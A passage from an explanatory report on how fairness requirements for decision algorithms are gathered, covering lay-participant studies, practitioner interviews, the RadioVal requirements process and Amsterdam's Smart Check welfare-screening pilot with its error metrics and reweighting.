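Another participant wanted to measure the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly labels as bad credit, which is the false positive rate in the earlier bank example. This criterion defines fairness as not making mistakes about people who deserve a loan. It does not compare groups, so a model could have a low overall rate while making most of its mistakes about one minority.

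Of the 32 self-defined criteria, 21 used ideas already familiar to engineers and 11 went beyond them. Ten of the rules about features excluded some features, which is known as unawareness. Three of the six new outcome metrics used the error rate just described, which is standard, and eight other criteria combined existing metrics. Participants were more original in deciding whom to protect. For example, one person defined the protected age groups as people under 25 and over 65, while experts working on credit typically protect only the young.

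The participants seem to have understood the material, since they averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test afterwards. But they had about 95 minutes, with a researcher present.

### The influence of the menu

Support for a criterion varied a good deal depending on how researchers asked about it. In the child-welfare interviews, where people could approve several criteria, 43% of the answers supported statistical parity. Nobody chose it in the first credit study, where participants picked a metric for each feature. In the follow-up study, two people wanted both statistical parity, meaning equal approval rates, and counterfactual fairness.

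The same effect appeared with rules about a model's inputs. The first credit study's analysis did not cover them, but 12 of 18 people created one when the next prototype allowed it. People who design such a process for a real system can therefore influence the result, even unintentionally, through the options they offer.

The options participants were given may also explain why studies disagree about how consistent people are. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave the same answer for an average of about 4.4 of the five traits, whereas most people in the first credit study switched metrics between features. Luo and colleagues note that the child-welfare participants had fewer metrics and features to choose from. The subject may also matter, since a wrong decision about child abuse is much more serious than a wrong decision about a loan.

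### From many preferences to one requirement

A bank can't give each applicant a separate fairness requirement, so someone has to combine the answers. Luo and colleagues discuss several options, including taking the most popular pairs of features and metrics, with the most common tolerance for each. In their data, the most popular pairing with a single defined metric was counterfactual fairness for telephone registration, which six people chose. A simple count would therefore rank telephone registration above gender, even though more people cared about gender, because they split their choices among many metrics.

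Combining participants' answers can also produce a requirement that no model can meet, even if each person's request is possible on its own. For age, one participant wanted equal approval rates among people who were not creditworthy, another wanted approvals to be equally reliable in each group, and three wanted equal approval rates among the creditworthy. The impossibility results show that if creditworthiness differs by age, no realistic model can meet all three criteria exactly, and these participants often allowed only small deviations.

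Voting would produce a decision, but someone would have to choose the voting rule, and that choice can determine which metric wins. Cheng and colleagues mention an earlier project, WeBuildAI, which used the Borda rule to combine people's preferences about distributing donated food. The rule gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. Suppose five people rank three metrics, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three people rank equal opportunity first, consistency second and statistical parity third. The other two rank consistency first, statistical parity second and equal opportunity third. Consistency wins by seven points to six, although a majority ranked equal opportunity first.

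*EARN Fairness* uses negotiation instead. The name stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate, and Luo and colleagues tried the process with 18 people without AI knowledge, again in a credit scenario:

1. In an individual session, each person explores explanations of the metrics, with examples from the model's decisions.
2. The researchers ask for the person's three favourite metrics in order, the tolerances, and the reasons.
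3. In a team session, people review the definitions together so that they share an understanding of them.
4. The team compares its members' preferences and negotiates a metric that it can accept, either from the list or of its own making.

Asking people individually before they meet as a group is sensible because it records everyone's opinion, so a confident speaker can't define the whole discussion. It also lets an observer see who yielded to others.

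Luo and colleagues describe how participants reached a consensus in the team sessions and identify strategies they used. This is encouraging, but the task called for each team to settle on a metric, and nobody had money at stake, so anyone who cared only mildly about a hypothetical loan had little reason to hold out.

All the participants also had the role of potential applicants. *EARN Fairness* cites earlier research on loans in which data scientists preferred group fairness, while lending experts cared mainly about individual fairness. Negotiations that included a bank would probably be harder, because the bank pays for defaults and can withdraw from the project. In their later work, Luo and colleagues warn that direct negotiation doesn't scale well, may end in deadlock and leaves in place any prejudices the participants share.

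### Retraining a model on people's complaints

People can also influence a model without choosing a metric. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked 58 lay users to look through a credit model's decisions online for 20 minutes and mark them as fair or unfair. Participants could also change the weight the model gave each feature. The researchers reversed each decision marked unfair, added it to the training data and retrained the model. Their dataset was newer and larger than the German one and had 49 features.

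In a second study, 66 people saw as they worked how their feedback affected two group fairness measures. The table compares the original models with versions retrained on everyone's feedback. The ranges cover the methods Taka and colleagues tried. The ratios compare the groups with the lowest and highest approval rates, so 1 means equal rates.

| | First study: before | After | Second study: before | After |
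|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0–66.1% | 69.9% | 68.0–69.2% |
| Approval ratio by gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Approval ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Approval ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.53–0.63 |

In the first study, the model lost a little accuracy and the approval ratios improved slightly, though all stayed below the customary threshold of 0.8. The gap in equal opportunity by marital status shrank more clearly, from 23 percentage points to between 19 and 21. Measures of individual fairness mostly got worse. The changes are small, so it would help to compare them with the effect of reversing the same number of decisions at random.

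When people saw the effects of their feedback, accuracy fell again, and the approval ratios for gender and age got worse. With one method, the gender ratio dropped below 0.8.

Part of the explanation is that each person saw only how their feedback affected their own copy of the model. On average, one person's feedback reduced the approval ratio for age by about 6% or 7%, depending on the method. Combining everyone's feedback reduced it by 7.5% with one method and by 23% with the other. Participants did not see the combined result during the study, so they could not object to it.

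The participants may not have been trying to equalise approval rates. Before they started, 31 of the 66 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 chose a statement about not disadvantaging protected groups. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than of any other feature, and on average they reduced it by 63%. A model that relies less on car ownership could be fairer by their standards without scoring better on a measure of fairness across gender or age groups.

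The loss of accuracy is ambiguous for a similar reason. Taka and colleagues measured accuracy against records of which clients had difficulty paying, and a participant might think a decision was unfair even if the client later struggled to pay. A bank would still want to know about the extra errors before adopting the model.

The online format costs much less than a two-hour session with a researcher, but participants found it harder. They rated its mental demand at about 17 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with about 12 in the study where people invented criteria with a researcher's help. Seventeen of the 66 complained of too much information or too little time, and 35 said they judged fairness partly by looking through applications and relying on intuition.

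## How development teams gather fairness requirements

Development teams have to satisfy a client, meet a deadline and perhaps fix a model that doesn't work yet, whereas the lay people who chose fairness criteria in laboratory studies had few distractions, and many had a researcher beside them. Most of the evidence about development teams comes from interviews and surveys, which record what people say they do. Few practitioners like to admit that they ignore fairness, so such admissions are probably more reliable than their accounts of good practice.

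### What practitioners mean by fairness

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. Most worked in teams of four to 12, in fields such as telecommunications, health care and banking. The invitations didn't mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

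When asked what fairness meant, 12 people talked about the quality and balance of the data, 10 about how the model behaves towards different groups or traits, and four about ethical responsibility. One had never heard the term. Another said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. But a model can be 90% accurate overall and still be wrong about every patient in a minority that makes up 10% of the total.

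When a participant was unfamiliar with the idea, the interviewers explained it and gave an example. Boufaied and colleagues report that participants' understanding became more nuanced as the interviews went on, but some of that improvement must have come from the interviewers' explanations.

Thinking of fairness as balanced data can lead to strange requirements. One participant's team wrote that "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". An engineer could test this, but it doesn't protect any group of people. Another participant saw a fairness problem in a dataset with more patients than healthy people, but that imbalance may make a model less accurate without disadvantaging any social group. Other examples were closer to what an affected person would call unfair. An engineer in Ecuador said that a model trained on American data kept making mistakes about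 black people.

### Who gets asked

Ten of the 26 practitioners described involving stakeholders or experts when they collected fairness requirements. Eleven described working on the data, for example by plotting it or removing outliers, and one used fairness metrics to find problems that needed a requirement.

The stakeholders in the quoted answers are mostly supervisors, clients, colleagues and specialists, and no answer mentions consulting the people a system would make decisions about. One participant said "we get instructions and requirements from superiors". Another met a finance department and agreed to leave out "special abilities" as a feature, apparently meaning disability. This is fairness through unawareness, and the participant does not mention involving disabled people in the decision. The questions were open-ended, so some practitioners may have consulted affected people without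 mentioning it.

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the goals of stakeholder participation in official guidance with what companies use it for. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, government bodies and Amnesty International, and excluded anything written by companies. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking each to answer most of the questions with one specific system in mind, and interviewed ten of them.

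The guidance gives five main reasons for involving stakeholders:

| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Shifting decision power towards affected people | 26 |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 |
| Anticipating risks | 22 |
| Improving public understanding and trust | 16 |
| Letting the public scrutinise and monitor the system | 15 |

The reasons practitioners chose most often were understanding stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), making the product easier to use (48%) and meeting customers' expectations (41%). Fewer chose legal requirements (28%), but those who did ranked them highly. Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected.

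Practitioners' choice of whom to involve followed the same pattern. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases. Although 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, such as loan applicants, but 11% involved them.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about the general public, because 4% of 130 is only about five people, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The low figures are more informative than the test result.

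Teams also tended to involve stakeholders late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), by which time a team has usually decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its intended users or other affected people, and nearly all said that management or the customer had set it. The procedures proposed in theory start with this decision, when outsiders could still say that nobody needs the system.

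Kallina and colleagues conclude that current practice does very little to shift power or build public trust. They think it does more to help teams understand a system's setting and anticipate risks, at least for the stakeholders a company earns money from. This assessment seems fair, since a bank that asks loan officers about a new screen may learn a lot about the screen but nothing about the applicants whose files appear on it.

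The sample was mostly male and based in Britain, and 99 of the 130 people came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people interested in it. If so, stakeholder involvement could be even rarer among AI practitioners in general.

### What pushes fairness aside

In Boufaied and colleagues' study, 16 of the 26 participants left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines. Six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value, which for some meant extending a deadline if they couldn't guarantee fairness. When fairness competed with unfinished features, 16 participants put the features first, including one who called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

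Teams often neglected fairness because nobody had asked for it. A data science manager said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". A developer said there had been no trade-off to make, because the project had no fairness requirement. The problem is circular, since nobody writes a requirement when fairness isn't a priority. A client could change this by putting a fairness requirement in the contract, though clients may have no more contact with affected people than developers do.

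One participant would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. This doesn't immediately help the people affected, but at least the customer knows about the problems and can decide whether to use the system.

Many teams also lacked a written record of their fairness requirements. Eleven participants said their teams kept these requirements on shared platforms such as Google Drive or Jira, a task-tracking program. Ten reported no official documentation, and one of these said that everything went through internal meetings. If the engineer who attended those meetings leaves, her successor may have no way of knowing that the team had agreed to keep a variable out of the model.

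Few teams checked the result with a fairness metric. Boufaied and colleagues give two slightly different tallies, but in both, at most three of the 26 used one. The others relied on general measures such as accuracy or made limited checks, if any. One participant, who worked on a chatbot, described rewording questions many times and picking the versions that made it react least to sensitive traits. If the team then used those versions to test fairness, the chatbot would pass because they were the questions least likely to reveal bias.

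Managers may also dislike what stakeholders say. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed thought the results of consulting stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. Seven said the results could clash with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said management responded only to the possible damage to the company's reputation.

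These accounts support the suspicion that organisations listen and then do what they had already planned. But nearly all the employees who gave them described themselves as defending outsiders' interests against the company's, and their managers might describe events differently.

### From the policymaker to the code

A requirement can also disappear when nobody opposes it. *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector. Five of the projects dealt with fraud, five with risks such as future need for social benefits, and one with facial expressions in education. The customers were mostly municipalities and other government bodies, whose staff were also the intended users.

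Teams can miss a fairness requirement as early as when they define the label. One developer wanted more discussion of what policymakers see as risks and biases, and said policymakers found it hard to grasp how many interpretations a "true positive" can have. A person labelled as one might have committed fraud or been unable to fill in the forms properly.

Suppose a city council wants to catch fraud without punishing honest mistakes. If the old case files label both as "fraud" and the developer trains the model on those files, the distinction is lost before anyone chooses a fairness metric. The false positive rate won't reveal the problem, because flagging someone who made an honest mistake counts as correct under those labels. The council might later receive a report that the model treats all groups equally, and have no reason to suspect that it flags people for honest mistakes.

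The next decision is which metric to use. Another developer said that the team defined metrics with the municipality, but that two team members made the final selection. A programme manager relied on the technical team's judgment about errors and bias, and a second manager discussed these with the data scientist but not with users. A product owner said that explaining bias analysis to users takes a lot of time and that even experts sometimes don't understand it.

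The manager thinks the question is technical and leaves it to the developer, who then decides, without overruling anyone, how many wrongful investigations are acceptable. Dankloff and colleagues conclude that developers end up as decision-makers and policy advisers, possibly without the skills for either role.

After delivery, the developers may no longer know how the system is being used. One said "we don't monitor what the municipalities are doing with the results", and added that it was hard to get a clear answer about how the municipality would use the model. Another interviewee wasn't sure that inspectors understood why the system had flagged certain cases. A requirement that a flag should only prompt a closer look could therefore fail in daily use without the people who wrote it finding out.

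Citizens were largely absent from these exchanges. A product owner described consultations with a citizens' council as usually based on conflict, and said it was difficult "getting them out of anger mode". The technical head of another project said that a council had rejected the model because it "did not get it", and described the rejection as a general no to technology. The council may have misunderstood the model, but it may also have understood the model and not wanted it. A process that accepts only comments on the design has no way to record an informed objection to using the model at all.

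Dankloff and colleagues counted how often each role came up in the interviews. Developers were mentioned most (189 times), followed by end users (107) and policymakers (92). These counts are a poor measure of involvement, because a complaint that end users were missing also counts as a mention of them. The researchers recognise this, and built a model called PARTS to describe the relationships that the counts leave out.

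PARTS stands for phase, actor, role, task and skill. A project team lists who does what in each phase, which skills each task requires, and who or what is missing. In the fraud example, "decide what counts as fraud" would be a task in the first phase that requires someone with authority over policy. If only a developer is assigned to it, the team can see that a policymaker is missing. Filling that gap is harder than identifying it, because a policymaker who joins the meeting still has to understand what the developer is asking.

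### Who is on the team

If developers make most of these decisions, changing who the developers are may help. This would be easier than organising workshops for every project, and there is some experimental evidence about it. In the study by Magalhães and colleagues, 54 software students worked in 27 random pairs on a fictional AI system for approving loans. Each pair had about an hour to rate 24 proposed features from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

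Eight of the features promoted fairness, such as considering other data for customers with a short credit history. Eight put fairness at risk, such as flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The other eight were neutral. Three reviewers from different disciplines had agreed on this classification beforehand.

After the task, the students privately answered questions about their backgrounds. The researchers then compared the 13 pairs in which at least one person identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 pairs in which both identified as heterosexual.

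| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness-promoting features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Total of these two (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Opposite decisions, such as giving a risky feature top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

On average, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected almost one more risky feature than the other pairs, but gave top priority to about 0.5 fewer fairness-promoting features. Magalhães and colleagues combine the two measures into a "pro-fairness score" out of 16, and the diverse pairs scored 0.42 points higher. They conclude that diversity in sexual orientation improves awareness of fairness.

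The evidence for this is thin. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small, and they reported no standardised effect sizes or measures of how much pairs varied within each group. The groups averaged 2.15 and 2.29 opposite decisions per pair (28 among 13 pairs and 32 among 14), a difference so small that one more in the first group and one fewer in the second would erase it.

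The researchers also collected data on gender, race, disability and other traits, then chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. The groups may have differed in other ways that affected the result, although asking students about their sexuality before pairing them would have raised ethical problems. The pairs labelled diverse could also include two LGBTQIA+ students, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a mixed pair from the effect of its members' individual views.

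The gap in rejected features is still large enough to justify repeating the experiment with professionals. The written explanations are consistent with this gap, because LGBTQ-diverse pairs referred more to inclusion, while other pairs more often weighed fairness against profit and the project's goals. But none of the students represented the loan applicants, and a diverse team of engineers would still have to find out what applicants want.

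### From workshops to 184 requirements

Some projects have gone further and turned the views of affected people into written requirements. *Altering Power Relations in Defining AI Fairness* (Gibin, 2025) describes one attempt, by the EU-funded MAMMOth project. The project interviewed 29 experts from computer science and the social sciences. It also held six workshops and collected 171 survey responses to learn how groups who often face discrimination by AI systems see fairness.

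According to Gibin, the participants had different ideas of fairness but enough common ground for the project to negotiate a shared view and translate vulnerable groups' concerns into technical requirements. Gibin argues that this requires shifting power from computer scientists to social scientists, and from experts to lay people. But this short conference abstract doesn't quote any of the requirements, so readers can't judge how fully they reflect the groups' concerns. It also doesn't report any effect on a finished system.

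*Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, 2026) describes RadioVal, another EU-funded project, in much more detail. RadioVal is testing an AI tool that uses breast scans to predict how a patient's cancer will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. Dantas took part in the project, but the account includes several facts that reflect badly on the process.

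The project gathered input from 148 participants, 40 of them patients or carers, through a survey of clinicians, two focus groups with patients, three rounds of workshops and six interviews. Two researchers turned the results into numbered requirements, each with its source, the reason for it, its author and a history of changes. Anyone who thought the author had misunderstood what doctors said in a workshop could trace the requirement to its source and challenge it. This record is much better than the undocumented meetings that some of Boufaied and colleagues' participants described.

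The team wrote 218 requirements and kept 184 after merging duplicates and rejecting those it considered infeasible or outside the project's scope. Some came from the project's funding contract and some from regulations. The rest, called stakeholder requirements, came from the consultations and background research.

| Source | Written | Kept | Rated "must have" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding contract | 44 | 44 | 38 |
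| Stakeholders | 158 | 125 | 40 |
| Regulations | 16 | 15 | 7 |

The team kept every requirement from the contract, and 86% of these became "must have", compared with 32% of the stakeholder requirements it kept. This is unsurprising, because a project has to deliver what its funder paid for. But it means the most important decisions came before the workshops, much as in the companies that Kallina and colleagues studied.

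Dantas describes the 184 requirements as consensus-based, but the five project experts who set the priorities agreed completely on only 76 of them (41%). Patients did not vote, because the team thought the technical wording would make it hard for them to take part. An expert who had been involved in the earlier consultations helped represent their views. The team discussed the most relevant and disputed requirements at the third round of workshops but did not take the full list back to every stakeholder group.

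The experts disagreed most about fairness requirement SI.33, which states that "prediction bias" should be prevented between patients of different races. Three experts rated it "must have" because they considered preventing racial bias a matter of principle. The other two rated it "could have" because the available training data lacked information about race, which would make the requirement difficult to fulfil.

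The project gave two points for "must have", one for "should have", none for "could have" and minus one for "will not have", then averaged the five scores. An average of at least 1.5 made something a "must have". For SI.33 the calculation is

(2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.2

This rule makes the requirement a "should have", even though a majority considered it essential. Averaging combined how much racial bias matters with how easily the team could prevent it. All five experts might have agreed on both and still given different ratings. Recording the requirement as essential and currently impossible to check would have been clearer, because a hospital deciding whether to use the tool would want to know both.

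SI.33 also lacks most of the detail an engineer needs. It specifies race as the trait to protect, but not a fairness metric or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The tool could more often miss good responders in one group, or more often wrongly predict a good response, and these two kinds of error could lead to different treatment decisions. Dantas doesn't report what happened to SI.33 after the vote, or any test of the tool for racial bias.

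In focus groups with a Polish organisation for young cancer patients, participants asked for information about further care and possible clinical trials. The team considered this valuable but rated it "will not have" because the project had no budget for it. Developers wanted software they could import into their own Python code, and they got it in medigan, a library of models that generate artificial medical images. The developers' request was easier to carry out because it was cheaper and fitted the project better, so the comparison doesn't prove that the team ignored patients.

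Dantas reports that the team significantly revised the content or priority of 116 requirements after the stakeholder workshops. This is the strongest sign in these studies that participation influenced a team's written requirements, though the total combines rewritten requirements with those that only changed priority. The younger and older patient groups also had different needs, so a single patient representative would probably have missed some of them.

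Dantas presents the study as evidence that the method is feasible, but did not measure whether it made the tool fairer or more accurate. To test this, Dantas suggests comparing projects that use this kind of participation with projects that set requirements from the top down. Comparing fairness would require measuring the finished systems' errors in each group of patients. RadioVal could not do this by race without the data that two of its experts knew were missing.

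## Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare screening algorithm

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted welfare recipients, adopted a fairness metric, and measured the model's errors before and during live use, so the case provides evidence that interviews with developers can't. The city also shared several versions of the model with journalists. Privacy law barred it from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms involved, says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that this is the first such arrangement its reporters know of.

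### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may arrive late. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy advisor and former fraud investigator. The figures appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) wrote for MIT Technology Review.

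The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also knew the risks from the national childcare benefits scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

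Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's previous benefits, assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that makes it easier to see how each feature affects the result. The model gave every application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

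*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, sets out three steps that followed a flag. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit. A wrong flag could therefore lead to an intrusive investigation, but not directly to a rejection.

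The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this data. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices. The files also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The developers had trained the model to distinguish between files that were already suspicious, but the city planned to use it on everyone.

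### The Participation Council's objection

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It did not get approval from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of the people the model would screen.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Council in autumn 2021. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account published on Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that they explained its purpose, its data and the bias analysis, then answered questions. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the members distrusted it from the start. Two more meetings didn't change their minds.

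The Council did win changes to the model. The developers used fewer variables than planned and removed age, which the Council considered a discriminatory way to judge someone's risk of fraud. But the Council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

The Council also argued in its letter that the algorithm was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If that figure is right, out of every 100 applicants the city would score the personal data of 97 honest people to find three dishonest ones. The city could answer that caseworkers already read all 100 applications, so the objection applies mainly to the additional use of people's data. The Council was also worried about a lack of transparency and democratic control, and removing variables could not fix that.

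The city accepted the Council's advice about variables but rejected its advice not to use the model at all, as it was entitled to do because the Council's role was only advisory. Openresearch.amsterdam says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the algorithm's development. That is a fair description of how features were chosen, but not of the decision to use the model.

### The choice of metric

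The city defined Smart Check as fair if it wrongly flagged the same percentage of each group's members, a measure called "false positive share". Officials had considered how a wrongful investigation affects people and wanted to spread that burden evenly.

The city rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city thought this metric focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on its overall effect on vulnerable groups. The hypothetical welfare office example supports that view, because honest applicants in one group were still far more likely to be investigated even though flags were equally reliable for each group.

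Published accounts describe the choice as the city's, and none mentions the Participation Council helping to make it. Officials decided how to judge the model's outputs, although the Council influenced its inputs.

### The first model's results

The city ran the first model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Human experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The journalists' analysis gives these figures for the original model:

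| Metric | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. But among people the model flagged, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong. If the city had used this second measure, the false discovery rate, it would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people and might have tried to correct it in the opposite direction.

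The groups' base rates explain the reversal, and the table contains enough information to calculate them. The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrong flags, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of the group that should not be flagged:

base rate = 1 − (false positive share / false positive rate)

- Non-Dutch: 1 − 17.68 / 43.88 = 59.7%
- Dutch: 1 − 13.70 / 25.86 = 47.0%

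The same figures imply that the model caught about 59% of the applications with real problems among non-Dutch applicants, but only 44% among Dutch applicants.

Base rates of 60% and 47% are far higher than the rates the city found in its normal work. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and more than half of investigations found nothing, so they would have confirmed problems for less than 3.5% of people. This is close to the Council's figure of 3%, although caseworkers presumably missed some cases. The base rates in the table look like those of files somebody had already picked out as suspicious.

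This affects what the city's metric means. Suppose the model wrongly flagged exactly 14% of all applicants in each group. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, the false positive rate among honest applicants would be about 35% and 26%, respectively. With base rates of 4% and 2%, it would be 14.6% and 14.3%. Meeting the city's requirement would therefore protect honest applicants in both groups almost equally in ordinary use, but not in data like the table's.

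The first model was clearly unfair by the city's metric. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

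### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Among the files labelled investigation-worthy, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining files, they did the reverse.

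A hypothetical example shows how this works. Suppose there are 1,000 past files from each group, and investigators labelled 600 of the non-Western files and 500 of the Western files as investigation-worthy. The team could choose weights that make both groups count as if they had 550:

| Files | Number | Weight | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.917 | 550 |
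| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.125 | 450 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 500 | 1.1 | 550 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 500 | 0.9 | 450 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer has any connection with the label. A feature that predicted the label only because it was a proxy for nationality no longer helps, so the retrained model should rely on it less. However, balancing the labels in old files doesn't directly control how many people the model will wrongly flag, so the team had to measure that afterwards.

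In the first measurements, the false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, a consultant who joined at this stage and managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

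The improvement came with a substantially larger gap in false discovery rates. A more accurate model might have narrowed both gaps, but reweighting adds no information about applicants.

The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting also increased this difference. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. A scorecard Amsterdam previously used had treated parenthood as a risk factor, and journalists found in 2023 that Rotterdam's welfare algorithm was biased against parents, so the city had reason to check. It evidently had the data too, since it later ran the journalists' tests on parents.

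Statistics Netherlands had worked on fair algorithms in consultation with Amsterdam's city executive. Its researcher says in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* that formulas meant to make an algorithm fairer don't always do so, and that the trade-off between group fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial dataset. Amsterdam's dataset had disputed labels and left out almost everyone the model would have to judge.

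### The live pilot

The pilot took place in 2023, but the sources disagree about the months:

| Source | Dates given |
|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center | Planned start in March |
| Openresearch.amsterdam | April to August |
| Algorithm Register | April to July, with an end date of September for the algorithm |
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August |

The pilot most likely started in April, the month given in both the register and the city's project account. March was only the planned start. The journalists give a later start in their analysis, which might refer to a particular phase of the pilot, but they don't explain the difference.

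The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying which applications needed investigation.

The bias had changed direction too. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these two groups more often. The team had corrected only for nationality, but the difference between men and women had reversed as well.

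The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of the training files warranted investigation. A threshold that suited those files would probably be too low for ordinary applicants. The journalists think the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. They find the reversed bias harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was applied to people unlike those in the training files, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

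Some of it may also have been chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22% more often than men. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in five pilots. The real counts may have been different, and the journalists describe the gap by nationality as substantial. But a pilot of this size can't measure small differences between groups precisely, and it is even less precise for smaller groups such as migrant mothers.

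This may help explain why the city's account of the results is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of better performance contradicts the journalists, who had detailed error counts from the city. Their account is probably more reliable on this point, but they depended on the city to run the tests, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its analysis.

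Comparing the pilot with caseworkers is difficult. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The register's description falls between these accounts, saying that employees checked the model's flags and could refer other applications themselves. If employees already knew the model's recommendation, their decisions weren't an independent comparison.

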